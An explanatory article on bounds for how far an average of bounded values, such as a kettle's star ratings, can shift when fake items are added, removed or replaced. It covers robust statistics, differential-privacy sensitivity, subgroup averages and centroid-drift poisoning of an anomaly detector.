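# How far an average can move when a few items are added or removed, and how this limits data poisoning

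## What does it mean to poison an average?

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering data to change what other people compute or learn from it. The target may be a large trained model, but the simplest target is an average, for which we can calculate exactly how much damage a given number of bad items can do. Suppose an online shop shows the average of 1,000 ratings for a kettle, each a whole number of stars from 1 to 5. The shop suspects that up to 20 of the ratings are fake and wants to know how far they could have moved the average.

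Twenty in 1,000 is 2%, which is a reasonable guess. The review site Trustpilot says it removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, or 7.4% of all reviews submitted, up from 6.1% the year before (SalesTechStar, *Trustpilot Trust Report*). Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews that broke its rules in 2025 and published more than 1 billion. These removal figures cover only reviews that were caught, whereas the kettle's 20 got through. Nobody has a direct count of the ones that get through, so the 2% is an assumption, and any conclusion based on it could be wrong if the true share is different.

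The ratings form a *multiset*, a collection in which the same value may occur several times and order does not matter. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) write such a dataset as a list of counts. For the kettle, the list would have five numbers (how many 1s, how many 2s, and so on). They define the distance between two datasets as the number of insertions and removals needed to turn one into the other. A single insertion or removal is an *edit*.

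The average is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. Every value must lie in a known interval [a, b], and the *range* is the width of that interval, R = b − a. For ratings from 1 to 5 stars, R = 4. The range depends on the values the shop's form accepts, not just the values people have entered. If all 1,000 existing ratings are 4s and 5s, R is still 4, because the next fake can be a 1. The attacker has to use the same form, so each fake can move the average only by a limited amount. If the form accepted any number, one fake could move the average anywhere.

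The *clean data* are the n items that would have been there without the attacker. The *observed data* are the N items the shop has. The attacker controls k of these, and the *poison fraction* η = k/N is the attacker's share of the observed data, here 20/1,000. The shop can compute the observed average but not the clean one, because that would require knowing which ratings to throw out.

### Other averages of bounded values

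Many statistics that don't look like averages are averages of values between 0 and 1. The share of five-star ratings is the average when each five-star rating counts as 1 and every other rating counts as 0. An accuracy score works the same way, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A win rate does too, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and sometimes ½ for a draw.

The empirical distribution curve takes slightly more explaining. Its height at a threshold t is the share of items that are at most t:

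F(t) = (number of items with value ≤ t) / N

The five ratings 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 have an average of 17/5 = 3.4, and the five-star share is 2/5. F(t) is the share of ratings at or below t, so F(2) is 2/5 and F(4) is 3/5. Each value of F is an average of 0s and 1s, in which a rating counts as 1 if it is at or below t and as 0 otherwise. A limit on how far k items can move an average of 0s and 1s therefore applies to every point of the curve at once.

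Star ratings can also be converted to values in [0, 1]. Subtracting a and dividing by R turns 1 star into 0, 4 stars into 0.75 and 5 stars into 1, so the five ratings above now average 0.6. Any result for values in [0, 1] can be applied to ratings by multiplying by R.

The share of five-star ratings among reviewers from one town is a *subgroup average*, so its denominator is the number of reviewers from that town, not 1,000. An attacker who puts all 20 fakes into a town with 50 observed ratings controls 40% of the ratings in that average.

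### What the attacker may do

In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane sort attacks by what happens to the clean data. In additive contamination, the attacker inserts new items. In subtractive contamination, the attacker deletes genuine ones, such as when a seller gets honest one-star reviews taken down. General contamination allows both, so the attacker can replace genuine items with bad ones.

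The shop sees 1,000 ratings in every case, but the clean data behind them differ:

| Attack on the kettle's ratings | Clean items (n) | Observed items (N) | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Remove 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Replace 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |

A replacement counts as two edits, one removal and one insertion. This factor of two often confuses people comparing results, because authors differ over what they count. Dwork and colleagues counted replaced rows in the first version of their paper and switched to insertions and removals in the later one.

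Removal also makes the poison fraction slightly misleading. If the attacker only deletes ratings, every remaining rating is genuine and η is zero, yet the average has moved. For deletions, one has to compare the 20 missing ratings with the 1,020 that should have been there.

Diakonikolas and Kane consider deletion a much milder threat than insertion in many settings, because an attacker who deletes values can only exploit extremes already in the data, while one who inserts a value can make it arbitrarily large. This reasoning applies to data without a known range. On a five-star scale, inserted ratings must also fall within the scale, so most of the difference disappears.

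### What the attacker knows

An *adaptive* attacker looks at the clean data before deciding what to change, while an *oblivious* attacker has to decide before seeing it. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of change to a dataset. At the weakest level, k items are picked at random and replaced with fresh honest draws from the same source. This involves no malice, but the average still moves a little. At the second level, the items are again picked at random, but the replacements come from a different distribution fixed in advance, such as one that always gives five stars. At the strongest level, the attacker reads all the data, then chooses which items to replace and what to replace them with.

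Being able to read the existing ratings helps with some attacks but not others. It doesn't help someone who wants to raise a plain average by inserting k ratings. The new average is (clean sum + inserted sum)/(n + k), so the best choice is k fives whatever the clean sum is. It does help with deletion. Deleting 20 ratings at random leaves the average unchanged in expectation, but an attacker who can read the ratings can raise it by deleting the 20 lowest. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) make the same distinction. The surviving genuine items are still independent draws from the population if the attacker discards at random, but they are no longer representative if the attacker chooses which to discard.

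An attacker's knowledge matters even more when ratings influence what people buy and rate next. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) simulates such a system and compares two strategies for a single malicious reviewer. The reviewer could rate many products, pushing bad ones up and good ones down, or submit just two ratings, giving the worst product the maximum and the best product the minimum. The two ratings consistently did more harm, but the reviewer has to know which products are really the best and worst. Part of the harm also comes through the behavior of later customers. The definitions above leave this part out because they treat the clean data as fixed and count only the edits made to them.

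Worst-case analysis assumes an adaptive attacker, usually because the guarantee then also covers weaker attackers. An adaptive attacker can imitate an oblivious one by ignoring what the data reveal. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves this for statistical tests, with a small adjustment to the attacker's budget. The adjustment is needed because the number of fakes can vary. If each of the kettle's 1,000 ratings independently has a 2% chance of being fake, the number of fakes averages 20 but often falls anywhere from about 11 to 29, so a cap of 20 would not cover every case. Another reason to assume the attacker can see the data is that product ratings are public.

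Assuming that the attacker can see the data is pessimistic, as Diakonikolas and Kane concede, but keeping the data secret gains little in principle. An adaptive attacker sees the data before corrupting it, and an oblivious attacker does not. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that any method that withstands an oblivious attacker can be made to withstand the corresponding adaptive attacker almost as well by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it. Their general recipe needs a sample that grows with the cube of the original size, so a method that used 1,000 items would need something like a billion, before counting other factors. They also show that some tasks cannot avoid a large increase. For example, estimating how many of m possible values are in use takes roughly √m samples when an oblivious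 attacker deletes items, and roughly m when an adaptive attacker does. I think the two attackers remain different in practice for somebody with 1,000 ratings and no prospect of a billion.

### Two distances

The word "robust" covers several properties. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists resistance to contaminated data, resistance to heavy-tailed data (data in which extreme values are fairly common) and the protection of privacy. Even for contaminated data alone, people use it for two different distances. One is the distance between the observed statistic and its clean value. The other is the distance between the observed statistic and the truth about a population, for instance the average satisfaction of everybody who bought the kettle. A simple inequality connects them:

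|observed − truth| ≤ |observed − clean| + |clean − truth|

The attacker causes only the term |observed − clean|, since |clean − truth| would exist without fraud. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars and the 980 honest reviewers are a random sample of buyers, the clean average will typically differ from the truth by about 1.2/√980, or 0.04 stars. If the sample is not random, because delighted and furious customers write more reviews than contented ones, the error could be far larger, and removing every fake review would not reduce it.

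A guarantee of an estimate's accuracy can also overstate how far tampering can move it. Iverson and colleagues illustrate this with the median of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, when an attacker changes one draw. The standard guarantee puts the median within about 1/√n of the true centre both before and after the change, which limits the shift only to about 1/√n. They prove that the median moves by at most about 1/n. With 10,000 draws, ignoring constants, these limits are 0.01 and 0.0001.

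For an average of bounded values, the limit on |observed − clean| follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whether the reviewers are a random sample, the seller's relatives or one person with 980 accounts. A comparable limit on |clean − truth| requires assumptions about where the data came from.

### Where the idea came from

Blanc and Valiant trace the corrupting adversary back to work by John Tukey in 1960, Peter Huber in 1964 and Frank Hampel in 1971. Hampel introduced two of the field's standard measures. One is the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel (2005) recalls introducing it on page 27 of a doctoral thesis, inspired by an earlier idea of Hodges about tolerance of extreme values. The published definition followed in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). Davies and Gather (2007), in *The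 Breakdown Point*, credit Donoho and Huber with the version most people now learn, which dates from the early 1980s. It is the smallest number of items an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far, divided by the total number of items, n. For the median of 1,000 unrestricted numbers, the attacker must replace 500.

This measure is uninformative for star ratings. An average of numbers between 1 and 5 stays between 1 and 5 whatever the attacker does, so it never breaks down in this sense, though it can still become useless. For ratings, the relevant measure is how far the average moves.

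Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studies what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If a tiny share t of items with value x is mixed into data whose average is m, the average becomes (1 − t)m + tx. This is a change of t(x − m), so the influence of x per unit of contamination is x − m. If a kettle's ratings average 4.2, a fake five-star rating has an influence of +0.8 and a fake one-star rating has an influence of −3.2. For a product this well liked, a fake one-star rating therefore lowers the average about four times as much as a fake five-star rating raises it.

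Privacy researchers arrived at a similar quantity for a different purpose. In 2006 Dwork and colleagues considered a trusted curator who holds sensitive records and adds random noise to answers about them, and they asked how much noise would hide any one person's presence. They scaled the noise to the *sensitivity* of the statistic, the largest change that one edit can cause over all allowed datasets. The privacy guarantee they built on it is now called differential privacy. The same definition of sensitivity works for any stated number of edits. Unlike the influence curve, which describes the effect of a vanishingly small contamination of one particular distribution, sensitivity measures the effect of whole-item edits on the worst possible dataset.

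Earlier privacy work concentrated on sums of values between 0 and 1. These are easy to analyze because adding or removing one item changes the sum by at most 1, however large the dataset. An average divides that sum by the number of items, which also changes when an item is added or removed.

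## How far can an average of bounded values move when k items change?

Removing or replacing k of n items moves the average by at most kR/n, and inserting k items into n moves it by at most kR/(n + k). For the kettle, each limit is about 0.08 stars. All three limits hold because the average of any group of ratings is between 1 and 5, so the averages of two groups can't differ by more than R.

### Removing items

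The five ratings 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 average 3.4. Deleting the 1 raises the average to 4, an increase of 0.6.

For the general rule, split the n items into the k that the attacker removes and the n − k that stay. The old mean is a weighted average of the means of these two groups, and the mean of the group that stays is the new mean:

old mean = (k/n) · (mean of removed items) + ((n − k)/n) · (new mean)

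Subtracting both sides from the new mean gives

new mean − old mean = (k/n) · (new mean − mean of removed items)

In the example this is (1/5) · (4 − 1) = 0.6. Both means on the right lie in [a, b], so they differ by at most R, and the shift is at most kR/n. With one removal from five ratings, the limit is 4/5 = 0.8.

The ratings 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 reach the limit, since deleting the 1 raises their average from 4.2 to 5. For any n and k, the average also moves by the full limit if k items are at one end of the range, all the others are at the opposite end, and the k items are removed. The bound is therefore *sharp*, meaning that no smaller number would hold for every dataset.

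### Inserting items

Removing k inserted items restores the original dataset, so insertion and removal move the average by the same distance. The larger dataset has n + k items, so the removal bound gives kR/(n + k) for insertion. An attacker reaches this bound when all n clean items equal a and all k inserted items equal b. For example, when values range from 1 to 5, adding a 5 to four 1s raises the average from 1 to 1.8, an increase equal to the bound of 4/5.

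Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) use this reversal to define removal in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. They define the amount of removal needed to turn one distribution into another as the amount of insertion needed to turn it back.

### Replacing items

When the attacker replaces items, n stays the same, so the average changes by the change in the sum divided by n. Each replacement changes the sum by at most R, so k replacements change the sum by at most kR and the average by at most kR/n. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives this proof for a single item, where two values can differ by at most 2, and gets a bound of 2/n.

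Many more datasets reach this limit than reach the limit for removal, because the attacker needs only k items at one end of the range and the rest can be anything. Changing the 1 in 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 to a 5 raises the average from 3.4 to 4.2, the full 0.8, whereas deleting the 1 raised it by only 0.6. In any dataset, the attacker moves the average most by raising the k smallest values to b or lowering the k largest to a, as *Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classifier using Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) points out.

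### Why replacement does not double the bound

Replacing one of n items moves the average by at most R/n. A replacement counts as two edits, but adding their separate bounds gives 2R/n, twice the true limit, because removing one item from n and inserting one into the remaining n − 1 can each move the average by up to R/n.

Consul and Williamson (2020) make this mistake in an appendix to *Balance is key*, a paper on private decision trees. They work with values between −B and B, so R = 2B. They correctly derive a limit of 2B/N for adding or removing one value, but then write that replacing a value doubles the limit, which would make it 4B/N. In the main text, they correctly give 2B/N for changing a value.

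The figure of 2R/n isn't false as an upper limit, but no dataset reaches it. To see why, let μ be the mean of the n − k items that stay throughout. Suppose the attacker removes k items at a and then inserts k items at b:

- the removal raises the average by (k/n) · (μ − a)
- the insertion raises it by (k/n) · (b − μ)

The total is (k/n) · (b − a) = kR/n, whatever μ is. The removal raises the average most when all the remaining items are at b, but the average is then already b, so the insertion can't raise it further.

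Suppose the kettle had 1,000 clean ratings with an average of 4.12. Deleting twenty 1s leaves 980 ratings with an average of about 4.184, a rise of 0.064. Inserting twenty 5s then raises the average by another 0.016, to 4.2. Together, the two steps raise it by exactly 0.08.

Doubling is correct for some other statistics, which may explain the confusion. The sum of values between −B and B changes by at most B when someone adds or removes a value, but by 2B when someone replaces −B with B. For values between 0 and 1, the sum changes by at most 1 in both cases. The change in a sum when someone adds or removes a value depends on where zero lies on the scale, whereas the limit on the shift in an average depends only on the width of the range. *Mean estimation in the add-remove model of differential privacy* (Kulesza, Suresh and Wang, 2024) gives the example of values between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.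 One more value adds at least a million to the sum but moves the average of n such values by at most 1/(n + 1).

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one person's data may change an algorithm's output probabilities. Kulesza and colleagues note that an algorithm with parameter ε for one insertion or removal has parameter 2ε for one replacement. But they prove that the smallest achievable worst-case error for a private average is the same whether privacy is defined by insertion and removal or by replacement, apart from terms that become negligible in large datasets.

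OpenDP's *Aggregation*, a documentation page for a library of private statistics, works through an example with ten values between 0 and 10. The library treats one changed record as a removal plus an addition and returns a limit of 1 for the average, not 2. However, the formula printed on the page uses the larger of |L| and U, where L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval, instead of the range U − L. The two agree when L is 0. For n ratings from 1 to 5, the printed formula gives 5/n, which is higher than the true limit of 4/n. For n values from −5 to 5, it gives 5/n when the true limit is 10/n, so anyone who applied it by hand would underestimate the possible shift.

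The library's actual output in that example is 1.0000000000000169, and the tiny excess is presumably an allowance for rounding. The derivations above assume exact arithmetic, but Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that on real computers one person's data can change a sum by much more than the exact calculation allows, and that essentially all the privacy libraries were affected. Integer overflow is one example. Suppose a program stores a running total in 8 bits, which hold the numbers 0 to 255, and starts again from 0 after 255. Fifty-one five-star ratings bring the total to 255. One more rating of 1 star sends it to 0, and the program reports an average of 0 stars.

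### Removing and inserting different numbers of items

An attacker might get 10 honest reviews taken down and post 20 fake ones. In general, suppose the attacker removes r items and inserts s, so the size goes from n to n′ = n − r + s. The sharp bound is

|new mean − old mean| ≤ R · max(r, s) / max(n, n′)

Setting s = 0 gives the bound for removal, r = 0 the bound for insertion, and r = s = k the bound for replacement.

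The proof becomes shorter after three simplifications:

- Rescale the values to [0, 1], and multiply by R at the end.
- Assume s ≥ r, so that n′ ≥ n. If not, swap the names of the old and new datasets.
- Assume the average rises. If it falls, flip the scale so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0, which turns the fall into an equally large rise.

Now let K be the sum of the items that stay. The removed items add at least 0 to the old sum, so the old mean is at least K/n. The inserted items add at most s to the new sum, so the new mean is at most (K + s)/n′. Hence

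new mean − old mean ≤ (K + s)/n′ − K/n = s/n′ − K · (1/n − 1/n′)

Since n′ ≥ n and K ≥ 0, the last term cannot increase the shift, so the shift is at most s/n′. It reaches this bound when every old item is 0 and every inserted item is 1.

Removing 10 of 1,000 clean ratings and inserting 20 new ones can move the average by at most 4 · 20/1,010, or about 0.079. Adding the separate limits for the removals and the insertions would give about 0.119.

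Extra removals hardly matter in the worst case. Twenty insertions alone can move the average of 1,000 ratings by up to 0.078, and adding twenty removals raises that only to 0.08. The worst case for insertion is a dataset in which every clean rating is a 1, so removing some of them adds little. Removals can matter a great deal on a more ordinary dataset, as in the kettle example below.

### Which size goes in the denominator

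There is another way to write the shift caused by removal:

new mean − old mean = (k/(n − k)) · (old mean − mean of removed items)

For 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 with the 1 deleted, this is (1/4) · (3.4 − 1) = 0.6, the same as before. But the denominator is now the smaller size, n − k, so replacing the bracket with R gives kR/(n − k), which is 1 star here instead of 0.8.

That limit is true but not sharp. The old mean includes the removed items, so it can differ from their mean by at most (n − k)R/n. Multiplying this by k/(n − k) gives kR/n again. The bracket in the earlier formula compares the removed items with the items that stay. These groups share no items, so their means can be a full R apart, which is why the larger size is the right denominator.

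When k is small compared with n, kR/n and kR/(n − k) are nearly equal. For 20 removals from 1,020 ratings, they are 0.078 and 0.080 stars. But if the attacker removes 9 of 10 ratings, kR/n is 3.6 stars and kR/(n − k) is 36 stars, although the scale is only 4 stars wide.

Published definitions of the attacker's budget also use different denominators. Blanc, Lange and colleagues let an attacker with budget η add nη/(1 − η) items to n clean ones, remove ηn of the n, or change ηn of them. The formula for additions makes the added items a share η of the final dataset. For the kettle, it gives 980 · 0.02/0.98 = 20 added items. In all three cases η is a share of the larger dataset, so the average can move by at most ηR, ignoring rounding to whole items.

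Blanc and Valiant also count removals as a share of the original sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* in effect counts removed items relative to those that remain. If the attacker removes 20 of 1,020 ratings, that ratio is 20/1,000, or 2%, while the share of the original is 1.96%. The gap grows as the attacker removes more. At a ratio of 1, the attacker has removed half the data and can move the average by at most R/2, but a reader who mistook the ratio for a share of the original would conclude that the limit is R.

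### A proof through total variation distance

Another proof of the same bounds compares the two datasets as distributions, which makes it easier to extend. The *empirical distribution* of a dataset gives each value the share of items that have it. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define the *total variation distance* between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. When there are finitely many values, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Deleting the 1 from 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 changes the shares like this:

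| Rating | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

The absolute changes add up to 0.4, so the total variation distance is half that, 0.2. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the factor of one half, which would make this distance 0.4.

The shares add up to 1 both before and after, so the total gained by some values equals the total lost by others, and each equals the total variation distance. The average moves furthest if all the lost share was at one end of the range and all the gained share is at the other. Therefore

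|new mean − old mean| ≤ R · (total variation distance)

In the example, the limit is 4 · 0.2 = 0.8. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves the inequality for any bounded function and any two probability distributions, where R is the width of the function's range.

We still need to show that removing k of n items produces a total variation distance of at most k/n. Gibbs and Su give an equivalent definition of this distance. If we draw one value from each distribution, and link the two draws to make them as likely as possible to agree, the total variation distance is the probability that they differ.

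For removal, the link works as follows. Draw an item at random from the original n. If it is one of the n − k that stay, use it for the second draw as well. If it is one of the k removed, make the second draw at random from the items that stay. Each remaining item then has probability

1/n + (k/n) · 1/(n − k) = 1/(n − k)

of being the second draw, as it should. The two draws can differ only if the first one picked a removed item, which happens with probability k/n. The denominator is the larger size here because the larger dataset is where the first draw comes from. Gibbs and Su have a case of this among their examples: the uniform distributions on the numbers 1 to n and 1 to n − 1 are at distance 1/n.

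The same method works for any mix of edits. If an attacker removes 10 of 1,000 ratings and inserts 20 fakes, the new set has 1,010 ratings. We pair each removed rating with a fake, which leaves 10 fakes unpaired. We then draw a rating at random from the new set and use it to choose a second rating from the original set. If the first rating is honest, the second is the same rating. If the first is a paired fake, the second is its partner, and if the first is an unpaired fake, the second is a random rating from the original 1,000. The two can differ only when the first is a fake, so the distance is at most 20/1,010, which matches max(r, s)/max(n, n′).

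Total variation distance depends only on the two datasets, not on which average is computed. For the kettle it is at most 0.02, so the share of five-star ratings, the share of one-star ratings and every height F(t) of the empirical distribution curve can each move by at most 2 percentage points. The distance can also be much smaller than this bound. If the 20 fakes have exactly the same mix of stars as the honest ratings, the distance is zero and no average of this kind moves.

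The inequality also cannot be tightened using the total variation distance alone. *Introduction to Machine Learning* proves that for any two distributions, some function with a range of width 1 has averages that differ by the full distance. In the table above, one such function is 1 for ratings above one star and 0 otherwise. Its average rises by exactly 0.2, from 0.8 to 1.

### What the shop can conclude about the kettle

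Suppose the kettle's 1,000 observed ratings average 4.2 and the attacker inserted 20 of them. By the general bound, the clean average is within 20 · 4/1,000 = 0.08 of the observed one, so it lies between 4.12 and 4.28.

The shop can do better because it knows the observed average. The ratings add up to 4,200 stars. The 20 fakes contributed at least 20 of these stars and at most 100, so the 980 honest ratings add up to between 4,100 and 4,180. Dividing by 980 puts the clean average between 4.184 and 4.265. In general, the clean average lies between

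(N · observed mean − k · b)/(N − k) and (N · observed mean − k · a)/(N − k)

This interval is about half as wide as the one from the general bound. It is also lopsided, as the influence curve predicts. Twenty fake 5s would have raised the average by only 0.016, but twenty fake 1s would have lowered it by 0.065. Twenty fake ratings could move the average by the full 0.08 only if every honest rating were at one end of the scale and every fake at the other, and then the observed average would be 1.08 or 4.92.

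The interval also covers the case of fewer than 20 fakes, because it only gets narrower as k falls. Near the ends of the scale, the formula may give an impossible value. With an observed average of 4.95, it gives an upper limit of about 5.03, which the shop should cut to 5. That limit would require all 20 fakes to be 1s, which alone would put the total 80 stars below a perfect score, but the observed total is only 50 stars below.

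The same calculation works for the other attacks. If the attacker removed 20 ratings, the shop adds back between 20 and 100 stars and divides by 1,020. If the attacker replaced 20, the clean total may be up to 80 stars higher or lower than the observed one, and the shop divides by 1,000. For an observed average of 4.2, the results are:

| Attack | General limit on the shift | Lowest possible clean average | Highest possible clean average |
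|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 20 | 0.080 | 4.184 | 4.265 |
| Remove 20 | 0.078 | 4.137 | 4.216 |
| Replace 20 | 0.080 | 4.120 | 4.280 |

The general limits for adding and removing ratings are almost identical, but a dishonest seller can gain more here by removing low ratings than by adding high ones. Inserting twenty 5s raises the average by 0.016, while removing twenty 1s raises it by 0.063, nearly four times as much. A shop that sells mostly well-liked products therefore has more reason to worry about honest complaints disappearing than about fake praise, at least for its average rating.

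These intervals use only the observed average and the number of edits. The full list of ratings can narrow them. For instance, if only five of the shop's ratings are 1s, the 20 inserted fakes can't all have been 1s.

### Averages of vectors

When each item is a list of numbers, or *vector*, the average is a vector too. The range R is then replaced by the *diameter* D of the allowed set, which is the largest distance between any two allowed points.

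The formula for removal still holds, with vectors in place of numbers:

new mean − old mean = (k/n) · (new mean − mean of removed items)

The difference between the means of two groups is the average of all the differences between a member of one group and a member of the other. Each of these differences has length at most D, so their average does too, and the shift has length at most kD/n. The linked draws still differ with probability at most max(r, s)/max(n, n′), and when they differ they are at most D apart, so the general bound is the same as before, with D in place of R. Gibbs and Su prove a closely related inequality, that the least average distance one has to move the data to turn one distribution into another is at most D times the total variation distance.

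Suppose the shop asks for separate ratings of quality and value for money, each from 1 to 5. The allowed points lie in a square with sides of length 4, so D = 4√2, or about 5.66. Twenty fake reviews among 1,000 can move the pair of averages by at most 0.02 · 5.66, or about 0.113. The shift is this large if every honest review has a 1 for both questions and every fake has a 5 for both.

With d questions, the diameter is 4√d, so the limit grows as the form gets longer. For 100 questions, the limit is 0.8. The average for each question can still move by only 0.08, but shifts in all 100 averages combine into a larger distance. This growth depends on the shape of the allowed set. If the values had to lie in a ball of radius B instead, the diameter would be 2B in any number of dimensions.

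The bound also depends on how we measure distance. We can write each star rating as a list of five numbers, with a 1 in the place for its star level and 0s elsewhere, so three stars becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The average of these lists gives the share of ratings at each star level. If we measure distance by adding up the absolute differences, any two different ratings are 2 apart, so D = 2. Twenty fakes among 1,000 can then change the five shares by at most 0.04 in total, with 2 percentage points gained and 2 lost. Half of the total change is the total variation distance.

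## Does collecting more data dilute the poison?

Collecting more data dilutes the fake ratings if their number is fixed, but not if they remain a fixed share of all ratings. A seller with 20 accounts can move the kettle's average by at most 20 · 4/N stars, where N is the total number of ratings. That limit is 0.08 stars with 1,000 ratings and 0.008 with 10,000. If 2% of all ratings are always fake, the limit stays at 0.02 · 4 = 0.08 stars however many ratings there are.

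Which case applies depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who pays for each fake review can afford only a limited number. But if the fakes come from many different sellers, their number will probably grow with the site, so it is better to describe them as a share of all reviews. The share of reviews that Trustpilot removed rose between 2023 and 2024, which looks more like the second case, though that share includes only the fakes the site caught.

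### Poison compared with sampling error

Honest ratings also give a slightly wrong average, because only some buyers leave one. We can compare this sampling error with the poison using an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose n values are independent draws from a population with mean μ, and every value lies in an interval of width R. Then for any t > 0,

P(|sample mean − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²/R²)

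Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

t = R · √(ln 40/(2n)) ≈ 1.358 · R/√n

With 10,000 ratings, the half-width is 0.0136R, or 0.054 stars. An attacker who replaces k of the n ratings can move the average by kR/n, which equals the half-width when k = 1.358√n, or 136 fake ratings out of 10,000.

| Ratings | Sampling half-width (stars) | Largest shift from 20 fakes | Largest shift if 2% are fake |
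|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.172 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.00008 | 0.08 |

The threshold is proportional to √n because the errors in the n honest items point in both directions and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n, whereas the errors from the k fakes all point the same way and add up in proportion to k.

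At 1,000 ratings, the kettle's 20 fakes can shift the average about half as far as sampling error does. If fakes stay at 2% of the ratings, the two effects are equal at about 4,600 ratings. After that, collecting more ratings mostly makes the shop's estimate more precise without removing the shift caused by the fakes.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution on the interval, so it usually overstates the sampling error. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a half-width of 1.96 · 1.2/√n. At 10,000 ratings this is 0.024 stars, and 59 fakes are enough to match it. The number of fakes needed is still proportional to √n, but with a smaller constant. Both calculations assume that honest reviewers are a random sample of buyers, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct a biased sample.

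### Subgroups

The dilution argument fails if the total number of ratings is the wrong denominator. Suppose the shop has 10,000 ratings and also shows an average for each region, and one region has 50 genuine ratings. Twenty fakes can move the overall average by at most 0.008 stars. If the attacker gives all 20 of them that region as their location, they can move its average by up to

20 · 4/(50 + 20) ≈ 1.14 stars

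This worst case requires all 50 genuine ratings to be at one end of the scale. If they average 4.2 instead, twenty 1s lower the region's average to 3.29, and twenty 5s raise it to 4.43. Sampling error is also larger in a small group. For 50 ratings, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.77 stars, which 12 fake ratings can match in the worst case.

Collecting more ratings from other regions doesn't protect this region's average. Collecting more ratings overall may not help either if the shop then divides them among smaller areas. Ten thousand ratings spread evenly over 200 regions give 50 per region, and a million spread evenly over 20,000 postal districts also give 50 per district.

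With m genuine ratings in the subgroup, k inserted fakes can move its average by up to kR/(m + k). For 20 fakes, the limit is 0.15 stars when m is 500 and 3.2 stars when m is 5. To keep the limit below 0.1 stars, the shop would need more than 800 ratings in the subgroup, counting the fakes.

If m is zero, there is no clean average to move, and the shop displays the average of the fakes alone. The number of fakes then makes no difference, since one five-star rating gives an average of 5, just as twenty do.

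### Moving windows

An average over recent items is also a subgroup average. If the shop shows the average of the latest 100 ratings, 20 fakes can move it by 0.8 stars, even if the kettle has a million ratings in total. But these fakes no longer affect the average after another 100 ratings.

The attacker can do more if the range of allowed values moves with the average. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes a program that watches network traffic for attacks. The program represents each request as a point and keeps the mean of past requests, called the *centroid*. If a new request is farther than a distance r from the centroid, the program raises an alarm. Otherwise, it uses the request to update the centroid.

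Suppose an attacker wants to send a malicious request that lies outside this radius. The attacker first sends acceptable points at the edge of the normal region, on the side nearest the malicious request. Each one drags the centroid in that direction, and the edge moves with it, so the next point can go a little farther. Eventually the malicious request counts as normal.

Kloft and Laskov write D for the distance, in multiples of r, that the centroid has moved toward the malicious request after i attack points. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centroid. For their first results, they also assume that the attacker sends all the new data.

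If the program keeps everything, the i-th attack point joins n original points and i − 1 earlier attack points, so it moves the centroid by r/(n + i). Adding up the steps gives

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement D. With 1,000 original points, moving the centroid by one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, and moving it by three radii takes at least 19,086. Nelson and Joseph had already analyzed this case in 2006 and found the same exponential growth in effort. If the normal region stayed fixed, the displacement would be at most i/(n + i), which is always less than one radius. There is no such limit when the region moves, but the centroid moves more slowly as points accumulate.

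Keeping all past data also makes the program slow to adapt when normal traffic changes, so a practical system may discard old points and keep the number at n. Each attack point then has the same weight however many came before it. Kloft and Laskov prove two results for this case:

- If the program removes a copy of the current mean each time, instead of an actual point, then D = i/n under the best attack.
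- If it removes a point at random, the expected value of D is i/n.

With n = 1,000, three radii now take 3,000 attack points instead of at least 19,086.

Most moving averages discard the oldest point, and Kloft and Laskov argue that this is no safer. It is somewhat worse for the defender, because the first n points to drop out are the original ones, which lie behind the moving centroid, and removing them moves it further forward. If the original points all sit at the starting centroid, each step adds (1 + D)/n to D. After n attack points, D is about e − 1, or 1.72, compared with 1 under the other two rules.

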